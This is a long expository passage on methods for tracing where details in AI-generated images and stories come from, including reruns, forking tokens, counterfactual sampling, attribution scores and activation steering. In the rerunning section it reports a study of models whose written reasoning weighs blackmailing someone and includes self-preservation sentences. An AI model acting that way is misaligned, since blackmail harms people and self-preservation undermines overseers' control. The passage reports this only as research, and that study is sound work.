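Researchers can use these tools to test how an apple ends up in a particular corner of an image. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the image model Stable Diffusion v1.4, which they ran for 50 denoising steps. They could predict where objects would end up from activations in the first step, when the model's estimate of the final image contained no visual clues. When they strengthened the apple feature in the bottom-right quadrant and suppressed it everywhere else, the prompt "An apple in a basket"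 produced apples in the bottom right. Interventions in the middle of the process could still change style but no longer layout, and late ones changed only minor texture.

So the model represents the apple's position early, and changing that representation changes the picture, but the corner seems planned only in a weak sense. The prompt gives no position, and the starting noise may well have selected the corner. If so, the position came from chance, and the representation carried it through to the picture. The experiment also doesn't show that the model arranged the rest of the picture around the apple.

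### Intention and meaning

Talk of plans and reasons invites an objection from the philosophy of language. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) start from the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Only the speaker's intention determines whether it is about an animal or sports equipment. They argue that language models have no such intentions, so nothing determines what the sentence means when a model outputs it. They extend the argument to unambiguous words by claiming that any string of marks could have endlessly many meanings, and that speakers' intentions determine which convention is in force.

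Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that the social conventions of English are enough to give a chatbot's output meaning. They say that when the chatbot Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true, whether or not a mind produced it. One of their arguments is that people who catch a chatbot inventing quotations call its statements false, and a meaningless string could not be false. They set aside the question of whether Claude itself means anything by the sentence.

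Details can be sorted into the four origins without settling this dispute, because the origins are causes: a prompt, a representation, a habit from training, or a random number. In a generated story, for example, a bat might get stuck in a window and beat its wings two sentences later. An experimenter can check whether the activations at the word "bat" carry a feature for the animal, and whether erasing that feature removes the wings from the story. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept a positive result but deny that the feature is an intention, while Stone and Stojnić could accept it and add that the sentence had its meaning regardless.

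Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat belief similarly. They ask whether a single hidden quantity, inferred from a model's outputs and interpreted as a degree of belief, helps an observer predict the model's responses to new prompts. They find that it does for highly capable models, and this finding doesn't depend on any view about whether machines have minds.

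## Rerunning the generator to see which details recur

The simplest evidence about a detail comes from running the generator again. In the earlier story that ends with a character hiding a key under a flowerpot, an investigator can keep the text up to the word "under", delete the rest, and have the model continue it many times with fresh random numbers. If the flowerpot recurs in nearly every continuation, the random draw at that point had little influence on it, but if it recurs in a third of them, chance played a large part.

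### Counting what comes back

Before rerunning the generator, the investigator has to decide what to keep fixed. In *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) separate variation due to prompt wording, token sampling and the reader's interpretation, and ask analysts to state which they vary. The sampling settings should stay fixed too. Changing the temperature flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities, so reruns at a new temperature in effect measure a different generator.

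The next step is to group the continuations by meaning, since "under a flowerpot" and "beneath the terracotta pot" are the same hiding place. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) adds a category for continuations that fit none of the listed meanings. In the example, this category would include a story in which the character ends up under a bridge and never hides the key.

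Say that 20 continuations give 14 flowerpots, 4 doormats and 2 in the leftover category (invented numbers). The flowerpot's recurrence rate is 0.7. The entropy measures how spread out the results are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = 1.16 bits

The entropy H would be 0 bits if every continuation agreed and 1.58 bits if the three groups were equally common. Raising 2 to the power H gives the effective number of outcomes, here about 2.2. The standard error of a rate p from n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 14 out of 20 it is about 0.10, so the result is compatible with a long-run rate from 0.5 to 0.9. With 200 runs, the standard error falls to about 0.03.

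How often a detail recurs also depends on where the model restarts. A restart at the word "under" keeps the opening paragraph, which already mentions the flowerpot, so the flowerpot is likely to recur. A restart from the first word might produce it in 3 stories out of 20. Each rate is correct for its restart point, and an investigator can find where the flowerpot became likely by moving the restart point back through the text.

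### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this at every token of texts by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. At each position they took every candidate token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, forced the model to use it, and generated 30 continuations. A second model reduced each continuation to an outcome, such as its final answer. The mix of outcomes at position t is then a weighted average,

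oₜ = Σ P(w | text before t) · oₜ,w

where oₜ,w is the mix that follows when the model continues from token w. A forking token is one whose replacement by a probable alternative changes the outcomes drastically. In their illustration, "Billy woke up in a" leads to very different stories depending on whether the next word is "hotel" or "spaceship".

One question in their data required the model to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the 34th token, where the text named Mia Sara instead. After that, the continuations converged on Mia Sara, who was born in another year. Other forks occurred at tokens as minor as an opening parenthesis. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows a similar case in a small Llama model. At a comma after "There are 4 friends", the model's more likely continuation left the birthday host out of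 the sum, while the less likely "invited" led to the right answer.

Bigelow and colleagues detected a sudden change in the likely outcome in 7% of stories, compared with 63% for a task about joining the last letters of names. The 7% is a poor guide to how often one word redirects a story, because the outcome was defined as which of two supplied endings the story reached, so a change of hero or setting would not have counted. It also covers only changes along the path the model took. When they included the alternative words the model could have sampled, the average chance of completing a story without sampling one that would strongly shift the balance of endings was only 0.27.

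Some apparent forks are noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) drew hundreds of continuations per position from two 8-billion-parameter models answering multiple-choice questions. Curves that were jagged with small samples became smooth with larger ones, except at a few real forks. The error shrank in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations, so halving it takes four times as many. Checking only some positions saves money but blurs the forks. With 30 continuations, the error near forks more than doubled when the gap between positions grew from 4 tokens to 16. The study did not test open-ended stories.

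The method normally needs the model's token probabilities, which some companies hide. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) does without them by generating 20 continuations per position and measuring how far the dominant meaning shifts from one position to the next.

A model may also regenerate a detail that the investigator has removed. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found this in the written reasoning of four models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Whenever the content of a deleted sentence reappeared, they resampled again, and they called the number of rounds needed to eliminate it the sentence's resilience. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the decision. Sentences that laid out a plan were harder to remove and influenced the decision more.

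A flowerpot that keeps returning must likewise have a cause in the remaining text or in the model's habits. Resilience doesn't show which, so it can distinguish a one-off random draw from something more stable, but not a plan from a default. Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten replacement sentences had little effect on the decision, while those sampled from the model had much more. An investigator who wants to replace the flowerpot should therefore pick an object from the model's own reruns.

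### Holding the prompt, then the seed

For images, an investigator can keep the prompt fixed and vary the seed to see how often a detail appears under that wording. They can then rerun a fixed list of seeds with one phrase of the prompt changed to see which details change with it.

In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) automated repeated runs of a fixed prompt. For each of 100 concepts, they used three ordinary prompts and three odd ones, such as "a cookie in a volcano crater", and made 100 images per prompt. GPT-4o then answered questions about each image, such as what shape the cookie was. The score was the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum, so 0 means that every image has the same value and 1 means that the values are evenly spread.

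Across 12 models, the average diversity score was 0.44 for single prompts and 0.57 when the prompts for a concept were pooled. The difference gives a rough idea of how much variety comes from the wording around the object. Newer models tended to produce less varied images, which makes recurrence a weaker clue for them. On single prompts, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.32 and Stable Diffusion 1.1 scored 0.54. Automatic labelling also adds error. GPT-4o matched the majority of human annotators on 90.2% of a sample of 1,000 images, so a detail present in every picture could seem to be missing from some.

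The seed strongly affects layout, at least in older models. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports on 1,024 seeds in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo. With a given seed, a horse stayed in roughly the same place when the adjectives in the prompt changed, and a bowl kept roughly the same size and depth. Some seeds also affected colour, with some producing greyscale pictures whatever the prompt and others tending to produce white skies. The layout measurements covered position, size and depth but not pose, so a separate test is needed to find out whether a seed also fixes a raised arm or a turned head. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) found that choosing reliable seeds made the number and arrangement of objects more accurate.

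In the 1,024-seed study, a classifier identified the seed used to generate an image more than 99.9% of the time. The noise therefore leaves a trace in the image, but viewers may not notice it, and a map of the regions the classifier relied on was hard to interpret. Switching seeds partway through generation had no visible effect, but the study used DDIM, so this result may not hold for methods that add noise during generation.

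Because the seed affects so much at once, overall similarity is a bad way to compare pictures. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues found in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) that standard similarity measures changed more with a new seed than with new style words in the prompt. It is better to count how many pictures share one specific attribute, such as someone wearing a scarf.

### An invented example: the red scarf

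Suppose an investigator makes 20 images of "a woman at a bus stop in January" and 20 of "a woman at a bus stop in June". A red scarf appears in 18 of the January images and 2 of the June images, although neither prompt mentions one. Score each image 1 if it has the scarf and 0 if not. The average over all 40 is 0.5, and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It splits into two parts:

Between prompts: ½ [ (0.9 − 0.5)² + (0.1 − 0.5)² ] = 0.16

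Within prompts: ½ [ 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 ] = 0.09

The prompt accounts for 0.16/0.25, or 64%, of the variance, and the seeds account for the rest.

That percentage depends on which two prompts are compared. If the investigator replaced June with February and got 18 scarves again, the prompt's share would drop to zero, although scarves would be just as common in January as before. The share can therefore be low even when the default is very strong. A high share shows that the scarf depends on the wording, but not that the prompt requested it, since the model may have learned to put scarves in winter scenes. It also doesn't show which word mattered. Attribution maps can help with that by scoring each word's contribution.

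If both prompts used the same 20 seeds, the investigator can also compare the images in pairs. The totals of 18 and 2 could mean, for example, that 16 seeds lose the scarf in June, two keep it and two never had it, or that all 20 change, with 18 losing the scarf and two gaining it. The variance is the same in both cases, so the investigator needs the pairs to tell whether a particular woman in January would have worn her scarf in June.

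### Keeping the same random draws in a text

A similar comparison is harder to set up for text. Resampling after a change to the prompt shows how often a detail would appear, but it uses new random numbers, so it can't show what would have happened to one particular story. Counterfactual generation changes something in the text and reuses the random draws that produced the original.

Reusing the seed is not enough, according to Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. When a model restarts in the middle of a text, its input has a different length, so the draws no longer line up with the tokens they originally produced. They solve this by saving the state of the random number generator at every token. They also use a particular sampling rule, known as Gumbel-max:

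next token = the w with the largest value of log P(w) + g_w

Each candidate token w gets its own random number g_w, equal to −log(−log r) for an r drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The sampler adds g_w to the log of the model's probability for w and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it.

In the earlier coin example, "Heads" has probability 0.51 and "Tails" has 0.49. If the draws are 0.2 for heads and 0.9 for tails, heads scores −0.67 + 0.2 = −0.47 and tails scores −0.71 + 0.9 = 0.19, so the coin lands tails. With the same draws, heads would win only if it were more than e^0.7, or about two, times as probable as tails. A new prompt that raised heads to 0.6 would still produce tails, but one that raised it to 0.7 would produce heads. When the draws are reused, the original token changes only if another token has become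 more probable relative to it, a property called counterfactual stability.

In an illustration by Chatzi and colleagues, a model generates a reply that gives blue as its favourite colour, followed by "It is the color of the sea." After they change blue to purple, generating the rest with fresh random draws gives "Thanks for asking." Reusing the original draws gives "It is the color of lavender," which keeps the sentence about where the colour occurs but changes its content to fit the edit.

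They also had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, who reaches a legendary island and loses everything, and then renamed her Maeve and generated the story again. With new random draws, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original draws, it followed the original through the search for the island, but Maeve then wished for her lost love and got him back. The name therefore affected the ending, even though nothing in the plot depended on it. This is only one story, and a tiny change in probabilities can change one token and alter everything after it. Such an effect shows that a word helped cause a detail, but not that the connection was deliberate.

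In a larger test with 2,000 questions and two models, replies generated with the original random draws stayed closer to the originals than resampled ones did. Some of that closeness comes from the sampling rule, Gumbel-max, which favours the original wording. Many sampling rules produce the same probabilities but give different results for what would have happened after a change. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) criticises Gumbel-max because it always raises the probability of the token the model first produced.

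The saved random states are usually unavailable for a text found outside an experiment. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to infer random draws that could have produced the text. Many sets of draws fit any text, so the result is a range of possible alternatives.

### Recurring without a reason

Recurrence can mislead because a model's default details recur as well as the deliberate ones. In Hamilton and Mimno's collection of stories from bare prompts, 56% of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". An investigator who saw only the reruns might think the prompt had asked for a lighthouse.

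Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured this sameness as the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name. If name i occurs cᵢ times among N characters, the probability is

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

It averaged 7.3% across models. In French stories, 16.6% of characters were named Leo, compared with 0.7% of births in the civil register, so the name's popularity does not explain the repetition. Instructing the models to avoid clichéd names did not reduce it.

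Models repeat more than names. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found repetition both within and between them. In its best-known example, answers to a request for a metaphor about time supposedly formed two clusters, rivers and weavers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the request 50 times with each of 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, and there were many rarer images. Among the answers that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of images was 1.86. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics tested.

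They also object to the similarity scores behind the wider claim. Two answers to one prompt share a subject and a format, so they can score as similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas passed the 0.8 threshold that the original study used as a sign of convergence. The original study's own pairs passed two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction.

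Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the original study had no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes them and covers 23 models and 13 languages. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between human answers to the same prompts. These scores don't separate shared style from shared ideas, but the lower human score makes it hard to attribute all the similarity to the prompts. Answers also varied more between models than within one, so rerunning a single model understates how much answers to a request can vary, and it helps to try other models.

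A more direct check for a default is to see whether the detail still appears in a context where it doesn't belong. Rassin and colleagues used volcano prompts to check this for cookies, 98% of which were round in one of their examples. For the lighthouse, an investigator could ask for stories set in a desert or an office. If lighthouses appear about as often in those stories as under the original prompt, nothing in that prompt explains them.

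### When the tulip is random and the flower is not

Reruns can also make a planned detail look random. In an invented example, a woman in a story finds a flower pressed in a letter and realises who sent it. The opening describes the sender's garden, and in the original the flower is a tulip. In 20 reruns from just before the discovery, the letter holds a rose six times, a tulip five, a lily four, a poppy three and a violet twice. Counted by species, the detail looks random, because the tulip's recurrence rate is only 0.25 and the entropy is 2.23 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32 for five kinds.

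The detail recurs in all 20 runs if it is counted as "a flower", and its entropy is then zero. The plot may require something from the garden, while sampling determines which thing. The same reruns are therefore worth grouping at more than one level, from the exact word to the detail's role in the plot. But a broad enough category, such as "an object", will always recur, so the category has to be one that could have failed to appear.

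Changing the story can test the link to the garden. If the investigator rewrites the opening so that the sender is a watchmaker, and the letter now holds a cog or a spring, the flower depended on the garden. If the watchmaker's letters still contain flowers, flowers are probably a default for letters in stories. Getting a cog wouldn't show whether the model had already planned the flower while writing about the garden, because the reruns would come out the same if it selected a matching object only when it reached the letter.

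## Tracing a detail back to the prompt

Rerunning a generator can show that a detail depends on the wording of the prompt without showing which words it depends on. Attribution methods score each word or sentence by how much it contributes to the detail. For an image, an investigator can read the scores from the network's attention or calculate them from its noise predictions. For a text, the usual approach is to remove part of the prompt and measure how much less probable the detail becomes.

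### Attention maps

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, turned Stable Diffusion's cross-attention links between image and prompt into a heat map for every word. At each denoising step, each attention layer contains several heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism. Each head gives every patch of the image a set of weights over the prompt's tokens, and the weights add up to 1. For the prompt "monkey with hat walking", the weights on "monkey" across all patches form a small grid. Some layers have coarser grids than others, so DAAM enlarges them all to the size of the picture and adds them up:

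D(word, x, y) = Σ A(word, x, y), summed over all steps, layers and heads

To draw a boundary, the investigator keeps the pixels whose total reaches some fraction of the map's highest value, such as 40%.

Tang and colleagues checked the maps against objects they had outlined by hand in 200 generated pictures. They measured overlap by dividing the area shared by map and outline by the total area the two covered. With the 40% threshold, overlap averaged 61% for ordinary prompts and 58% for odd prompts with swapped nouns. Marking the whole picture every time would have scored about 20%.

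An adjective's map often extends well beyond the object the adjective describes. In "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" covered much of the picture, and the shed was plainly not clean. When Tang and colleagues held the layout fixed, changing "rusty" to "metallic" turned the shed grey, and changing it to "wooden" made the shed wooden. So the adjective did influence the shed, as the map indicated. But the prompt asked for a clean shed, so the rust on its walls was not requested, even though a word in the prompt caused it.

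Newer image models such as Flux process text and image patches together in the same attention layers and update the encoding of the prompt at each layer. For these, Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, add extra tokens for concepts that the user lists, such as "scarf", "coat" and "sky". The concept tokens take in information from the image patches and from each other, but the patches and the prompt ignore them, so the picture stays the same. The method then compares the attention layer's output vector o for each patch with the output vector for each concept:

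score(patch, concept) = softmax( o_patch · o_concept )

The softmax turns each patch's scores into shares across the listed concepts, and the method averages those shares over several layers. On 4,276 photographs with outlined objects, the overlap was 71%, compared with 60% for Flux's ordinary cross-attention and 65% for DAAM on the older model SDXL.

A listed concept doesn't have to be in the prompt. An investigator could get a sharp map for "scarf" from an image generated with the prompt "a woman at a bus stop in January". The map would locate the scarf without explaining why the model included it.

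### Comparing predictions with and without a word

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, measure how much a word changes the model's noise predictions. They take a finished picture and add random noise to it. The model predicts that noise twice, once from the full prompt and once from the prompt without the word. They square the difference between the predictions at each pixel, average it over many random draws of noise, and add up the results over noise levels from faint to overwhelming. The total is the information that word w carries about pixel j, given the rest of the prompt c:

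iⱼ(x; w | c) = ½ ∫ E[ ( ε̂(x_α | c) − ε̂(x_α | c, w) )ⱼ² ] dα

Here x_α is the picture x at noise level α, ε̂ is the predicted noise, and E is the average over draws. In an invented example, three noise levels, one unit apart, give average squared differences of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.02 at some pixel. Half their sum is 0.08 nats, or about 0.12 bits.

The result counts as information because a model that predicts the noise better with a word than without it in effect assigns the picture a higher probability given that word. This relation is exact for a perfect denoiser, but a trained network only approximates one, so the estimate may be too high or too low.

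Kong and colleagues tested whether the scores predict changes in an image by converting real photographs back into starting noise and regenerating them with one word missing from the caption. One photograph showed a woman on a hospital bed. The attention map for "bed" highlighted the bed, but the word carried little information given the rest of the caption, and deleting it left the bed in place. Across their examples, information predicted the overall amount of change much better than attention did. Neither predicted well which pixels would change when a small edit altered the whole picture. A low information score was more dependable than a high one, since it generally meant that deleting the word would change little.

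The hospital bed is hard to classify by origin because the caption mentions it, but the model would have included it by default anyway. A score that measures what the word adds to the rest of the caption will therefore be low, even though the caption explicitly requests the bed.

Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, address this overlap by splitting the information from two phrases into four parts:

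i(w₁, w₂; x) = r + u₁ + u₂ + s

The redundancy r is the information both phrases convey, u₁ and u₂ are what only the first and only the second convey, and the synergy s is what they convey only in combination. Suppose "bat" carries 1.0 bit about a region of the picture, "baseball" carries 1.5, and the two together carry 4.0. If 0.5 bits are redundant, "bat" has 0.5 bits of its own and "baseball" has 1.0, which leaves 2.0 bits of synergy. These numbers are invented, but Zawar and colleagues found high synergy between the two words in a picture of a man swinging a baseball bat. With both words in the prompt, the model draws sports equipment instead of an animal.

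In one prompt that mentioned a mouse and a laptop, the word "mouse" was highly redundant. Removing it from the prompt barely changed the picture, while removing "laptop" changed it drastically. Both the attention map and Kong and colleagues' measure had given "mouse" a high score, so a high score from either can overstate a word's effect on the picture.

Redundancy may also help identify defaults. On a scale from 0 to 1, "doctor" had a redundancy of 0.87 with "male" and 0.09 with "female". If "doctor" already conveys most of what "male" would add, the model probably draws a man when the prompt doesn't specify gender. Generating many pictures of "a doctor" and counting the men would test this directly. The redundancy formula uses the probability of each phrase, which Zawar and colleagues take from BERT, a separate language model that has no part in making the picture. Some of the difference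 between two scores could come from how common the phrases are in text.

### How much of a picture is fine detail

*On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (Premkumar, 2026) reports that a label or prompt accounts for very little of the information in a picture. The study covers models that work directly on pixels, trained on collections of small images with class labels such as "dog". It estimates that the label accounts for between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the information that the network supplies in turning noise into a picture. Much of the rest goes into small-scale texture, where neighbouring pixels must match closely, and the model supplies that information mostly in the last steps.

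Premkumar also tested which steps the label matters for. An encoder that never received the labels learned to produce two short summaries of each image, one for the diffusion model to use in the final, least noisy steps and one for all the earlier steps. With handwritten digits, and with the final stage covering a tenth of the process, the summaries for the earlier steps separated the digits clearly, while those for the final steps showed little grouping by digit. The label is therefore linked to what the picture shows, and hardly at all to its texture.

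The other 99.9% of a picture is not necessarily filler. A label drawn from ten classes can carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so its share was bound to be small. A prompt that asks for a herringbone coat gives more information, some of it about texture. Much of the texture is not arbitrary either, because it makes fur look like fur. Premkumar's division also puts an unrequested scarf on the same side as the requested woman wearing it, since both are part of what the picture shows.

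The finding makes it likely that the word "basket" has little influence on the exact weave of a basket. This conclusion needs care with the many image generators that run diffusion on a compressed image, because a separate decoder produces much of the fine texture.

### Deleting a sentence from a prompt

For text, the most direct method is to delete part of the prompt and recalculate the probability of the detail. Take this invented prompt for the story about the key:

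1. Write a story about a woman who leaves home for a week.
2. Her neighbour is a keen gardener.
3. Keep it under 300 words.

In the story, she leaves her key under a flowerpot. Suppose that at the point where "flowerpot" appears, the model gives the word a probability of 0.60. The investigator keeps the story up to that point, deletes sentence 2 from the prompt, and gets 0.12. The score for the sentence is the drop in log-probability:

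log 0.60 − log 0.12 = log 5 ≈ 1.61

Deleting sentence 3 leaves the probability at 0.60, so that sentence scores 0. The flowerpot depends on the gardener and not on the word limit.

The score would be much lower if the story's opening had already mentioned the flowerpot. With that opening still in place, the word might keep a probability of 0.58 after the deletion, and the gardener would score only 0.03. The gardener sentence would still have influenced the ending, but through the model's own earlier text. One remedy is to score the flowerpot where it first appears. Another is to trace influence back through the earlier output to the prompt, as *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does.

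An investigator who can't see the model's probabilities can delete part of the prompt and resample. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example with an arithmetic problem about workers doing a puzzle. The model originally answered 1 hour in all five samples. Removing the instruction to convert units changed all five answers. Removing the size of the puzzle and the speed of the workers changed only one, although the model could no longer do the calculation. It gave small, generic numbers of hours instead, four of which happened to match the original answer. So a detail can survive a deletion because the model's default matches what the prompt required.

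Scoring words by gradient takes less computation than deleting them one at a time. The investigator calculates how fast the log-probability of the output would change if the numbers encoding a word changed slightly, and a single backward pass through the network gives this for every word at once. But gradients can be misleading about large changes, such as deleting a word. If the prompt contains so much evidence for the flowerpot that its probability is 0.998, the gradient is close to zero, yet deleting the main piece of evidence might still lower the probability to 0.12.

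Deleting sentences one at a time requires a run for each sentence and misses combinations. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete random subsets instead. Each sentence has an even chance of staying in, and the model recalculates the probability p of the original statement for each version of the prompt. They then fit a simple sum to the results:

log( p / (1 − p) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

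Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was kept and 0 if it was removed, and the fitted weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This keeps the number of runs low. In one example, 32 versions of a 98-sentence context were enough.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on two small language models by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and by using the scores to predict the effect of new random deletions. ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat scores from attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and single deletions. It was worse at predicting the effect of deleting individual words, perhaps because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

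Deleting part of the prompt can also change the meaning of the rest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John. If the model learned a fact in training, deleting the sentence that states it may not change the output, even if the model used that sentence.

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes trained to tell from a model's activations whether an answer came from the context or from training. When either source would have been enough, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. Deleting the context can't confirm that figure, because the model could give the same answer without it.

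### Objections to attribution scores

High attention to a word does not establish that the word affected the output. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes experiments that inserted a false topic into language models by altering their activations. Some attention heads then attended to the word for the true topic but passed on the false one. Small amounts of attention can also have large effects. On unaltered prompts, the last few positions before the answer accounted for only 6–8% of the attention to the true topic. That share carried most of the causal effect in a 7-billion-parameter model, but much less in a 14-billion-parameter model.

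The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output is older than these models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that text classifiers could often reach the same prediction with very different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the existence of alternative weights doesn't make the original ones uninformative. They found that a simpler model performed better when guided by the original weights than by the alternatives.

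A newer defence of using attention is to learn which attention heads are reliable. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) fits a combination of heads to the measured effects of deletions and matches the quality of methods that need far more computation. This works because the deletions provide evidence about causes, and attention can then predict their effects quickly. For images, *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) similarly selects heads by their relevance to a concept instead of averaging them all.

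Some gradient-based maps may reveal little about what a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, which should change any map that explains what the network learned. Plain gradients passed this test, but some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same map as before. They were in effect outlining the edges in the picture. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of the failures could come from the choice of tasks, since the object a trained network should highlight was also the most prominent thing in the image. Even so, the test is easy to run, and a map that barely changes when the weights are randomized is poor evidence about why a network drew a scarf.

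Additive scores also have limits that no better choice of scores can remove. Suppose a prompt mentions the gardener in two sentences. Deleting either sentence alone has no effect on the flowerpot's log-probability, but deleting both lowers it by 1.6. Each sentence would then have to score 0 and the two scores would have to add up to 1.6, which is impossible.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and whose scores for a sum of two models equal the sum of each model's scores. SHAP and integrated gradients, two widely used methods, do both. For sufficiently flexible models, such scores can be no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a change in a feature, because models with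 identical scores can respond in opposite ways.

The theorem leaves room for a narrower use of attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, deleting both sentences about the gardener answers the question "Would the flowerpot still be there without the gardener?" for that prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for ContextCite: set aside some random deletions and check whether the fitted scores predict their effects. Repeated sentences would lead to bad predictions in this check.

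### When no word accounts for the detail

Before concluding that the prompt did not affect a detail, an investigator should delete related words together and score the detail at its first appearance. Otherwise, the hospital bed and the twice-mentioned gardener would both look irrelevant. If the scores are still low, and the detail doesn't merely coincide with something the prompt required, no word in the prompt accounts for it.

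That result rules out a request but not the other three origins. In a story, a man named Elias might toss a coin, get heads, and recite a couplet, none of which the prompt mentions. The name may be a default, the heads may be random, and the model may have represented the couplet's last rhyme before starting the last line. All three details could score close to zero for every sentence of the prompt.

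## Finding when an image model settles what the prompt leaves open

A picture made from the prompt "a photo of a person" has to show someone of some apparent gender and age, although the prompt mentions neither. An image model makes an implicit choice when it settles such an attribute, whatever the cause. Even when no word in the prompt accounts for a detail, an investigator can find out when the model settled it by looking for the earliest denoising step at which the activations predict the detail and the last step at which an intervention can change it.

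### Training probes on pictures from a vague prompt

Earlier studies mostly fed a specific prompt, such as "a photo of a man", into selected layers to see which of them changed the picture. This locates the layers that respond to an explicit request, but other layers may matter when the prompt leaves a detail open. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, therefore gave Stable Diffusion v1.5 general prompts, such as "a photo of a person", and saved the activations of each layer at each denoising step. An image classifier labelled every finished picture, for example as showing a man or a woman. For each layer and step, they trained a probe to predict this label from the activations, averaged over the whole image. They used about 3,000 samples.

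The probes were less accurate in the first steps than in later ones. The early activations may contain more information than these scores reflect, because averaging over the image discards information about where each cue lies.

Training a probe also requires pictures with both outcomes. The general prompts produced so few old people that Zaleska and colleagues had to add hints such as "a person with gray hair". With a default as strong as the clocks at 10:10, there would be almost no contrasting pictures to train on, so the method works best for details that vary from seed to seed.

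### Self-attention and cross-attention

The network has cross-attention layers, which link the image to the prompt, and self-attention layers, which relate patches of the image to one another. Probes for gender were generally more accurate just after self-attention than just after cross-attention, and they were most accurate near the middle of the network.

To test whether this information affects the picture, Zaleska and colleagues pushed the activations h along the probe's direction w:

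h′ = h + α · w / ‖w‖

The number α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction, for example towards "old" or away from it. They applied the push in two to four layers, starting after the first 15 steps. To even out the groups, they drew a target group at random for each batch of pictures. They measured the remaining imbalance as the distance between the target and actual shares. If the target was half men and half women and a model drew 90% men, the imbalance would be √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57.

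They also tried retraining the layers instead of steering them. They generated pictures from a specific prompt, such as "a face of a young doctor", and trained the model on them with the general caption "a face of a doctor". The table shows the imbalance under each method (lower is better).

| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
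| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Retraining cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Retraining self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

Steering worked better after self-attention for all three attributes, but retraining gave better results in cross-attention layers for age and race. The steering result is not independent of the probe result, because a more accurate probe usually supplies a better direction to steer in.

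Steering also worked on larger models. In FLUX, steering ten selected layers towards women raised their share from 61% to 98%, and steering towards men raised theirs from 39% to 95%. In SDXL, the prompt "a photo of the USA president" usually produces Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. Steering 100 such pictures towards Obama succeeded in 83% of cases with the 20 self-attention layers that had the best probes, 51% with 20 random layers and 91% with all 70. Steering all 70 changed the rest of the picture most. Some of the successes with random layers may be pictures that would have shown Obama anyway, but the 51% rate is still a reason to doubt that only the selected layers matter.

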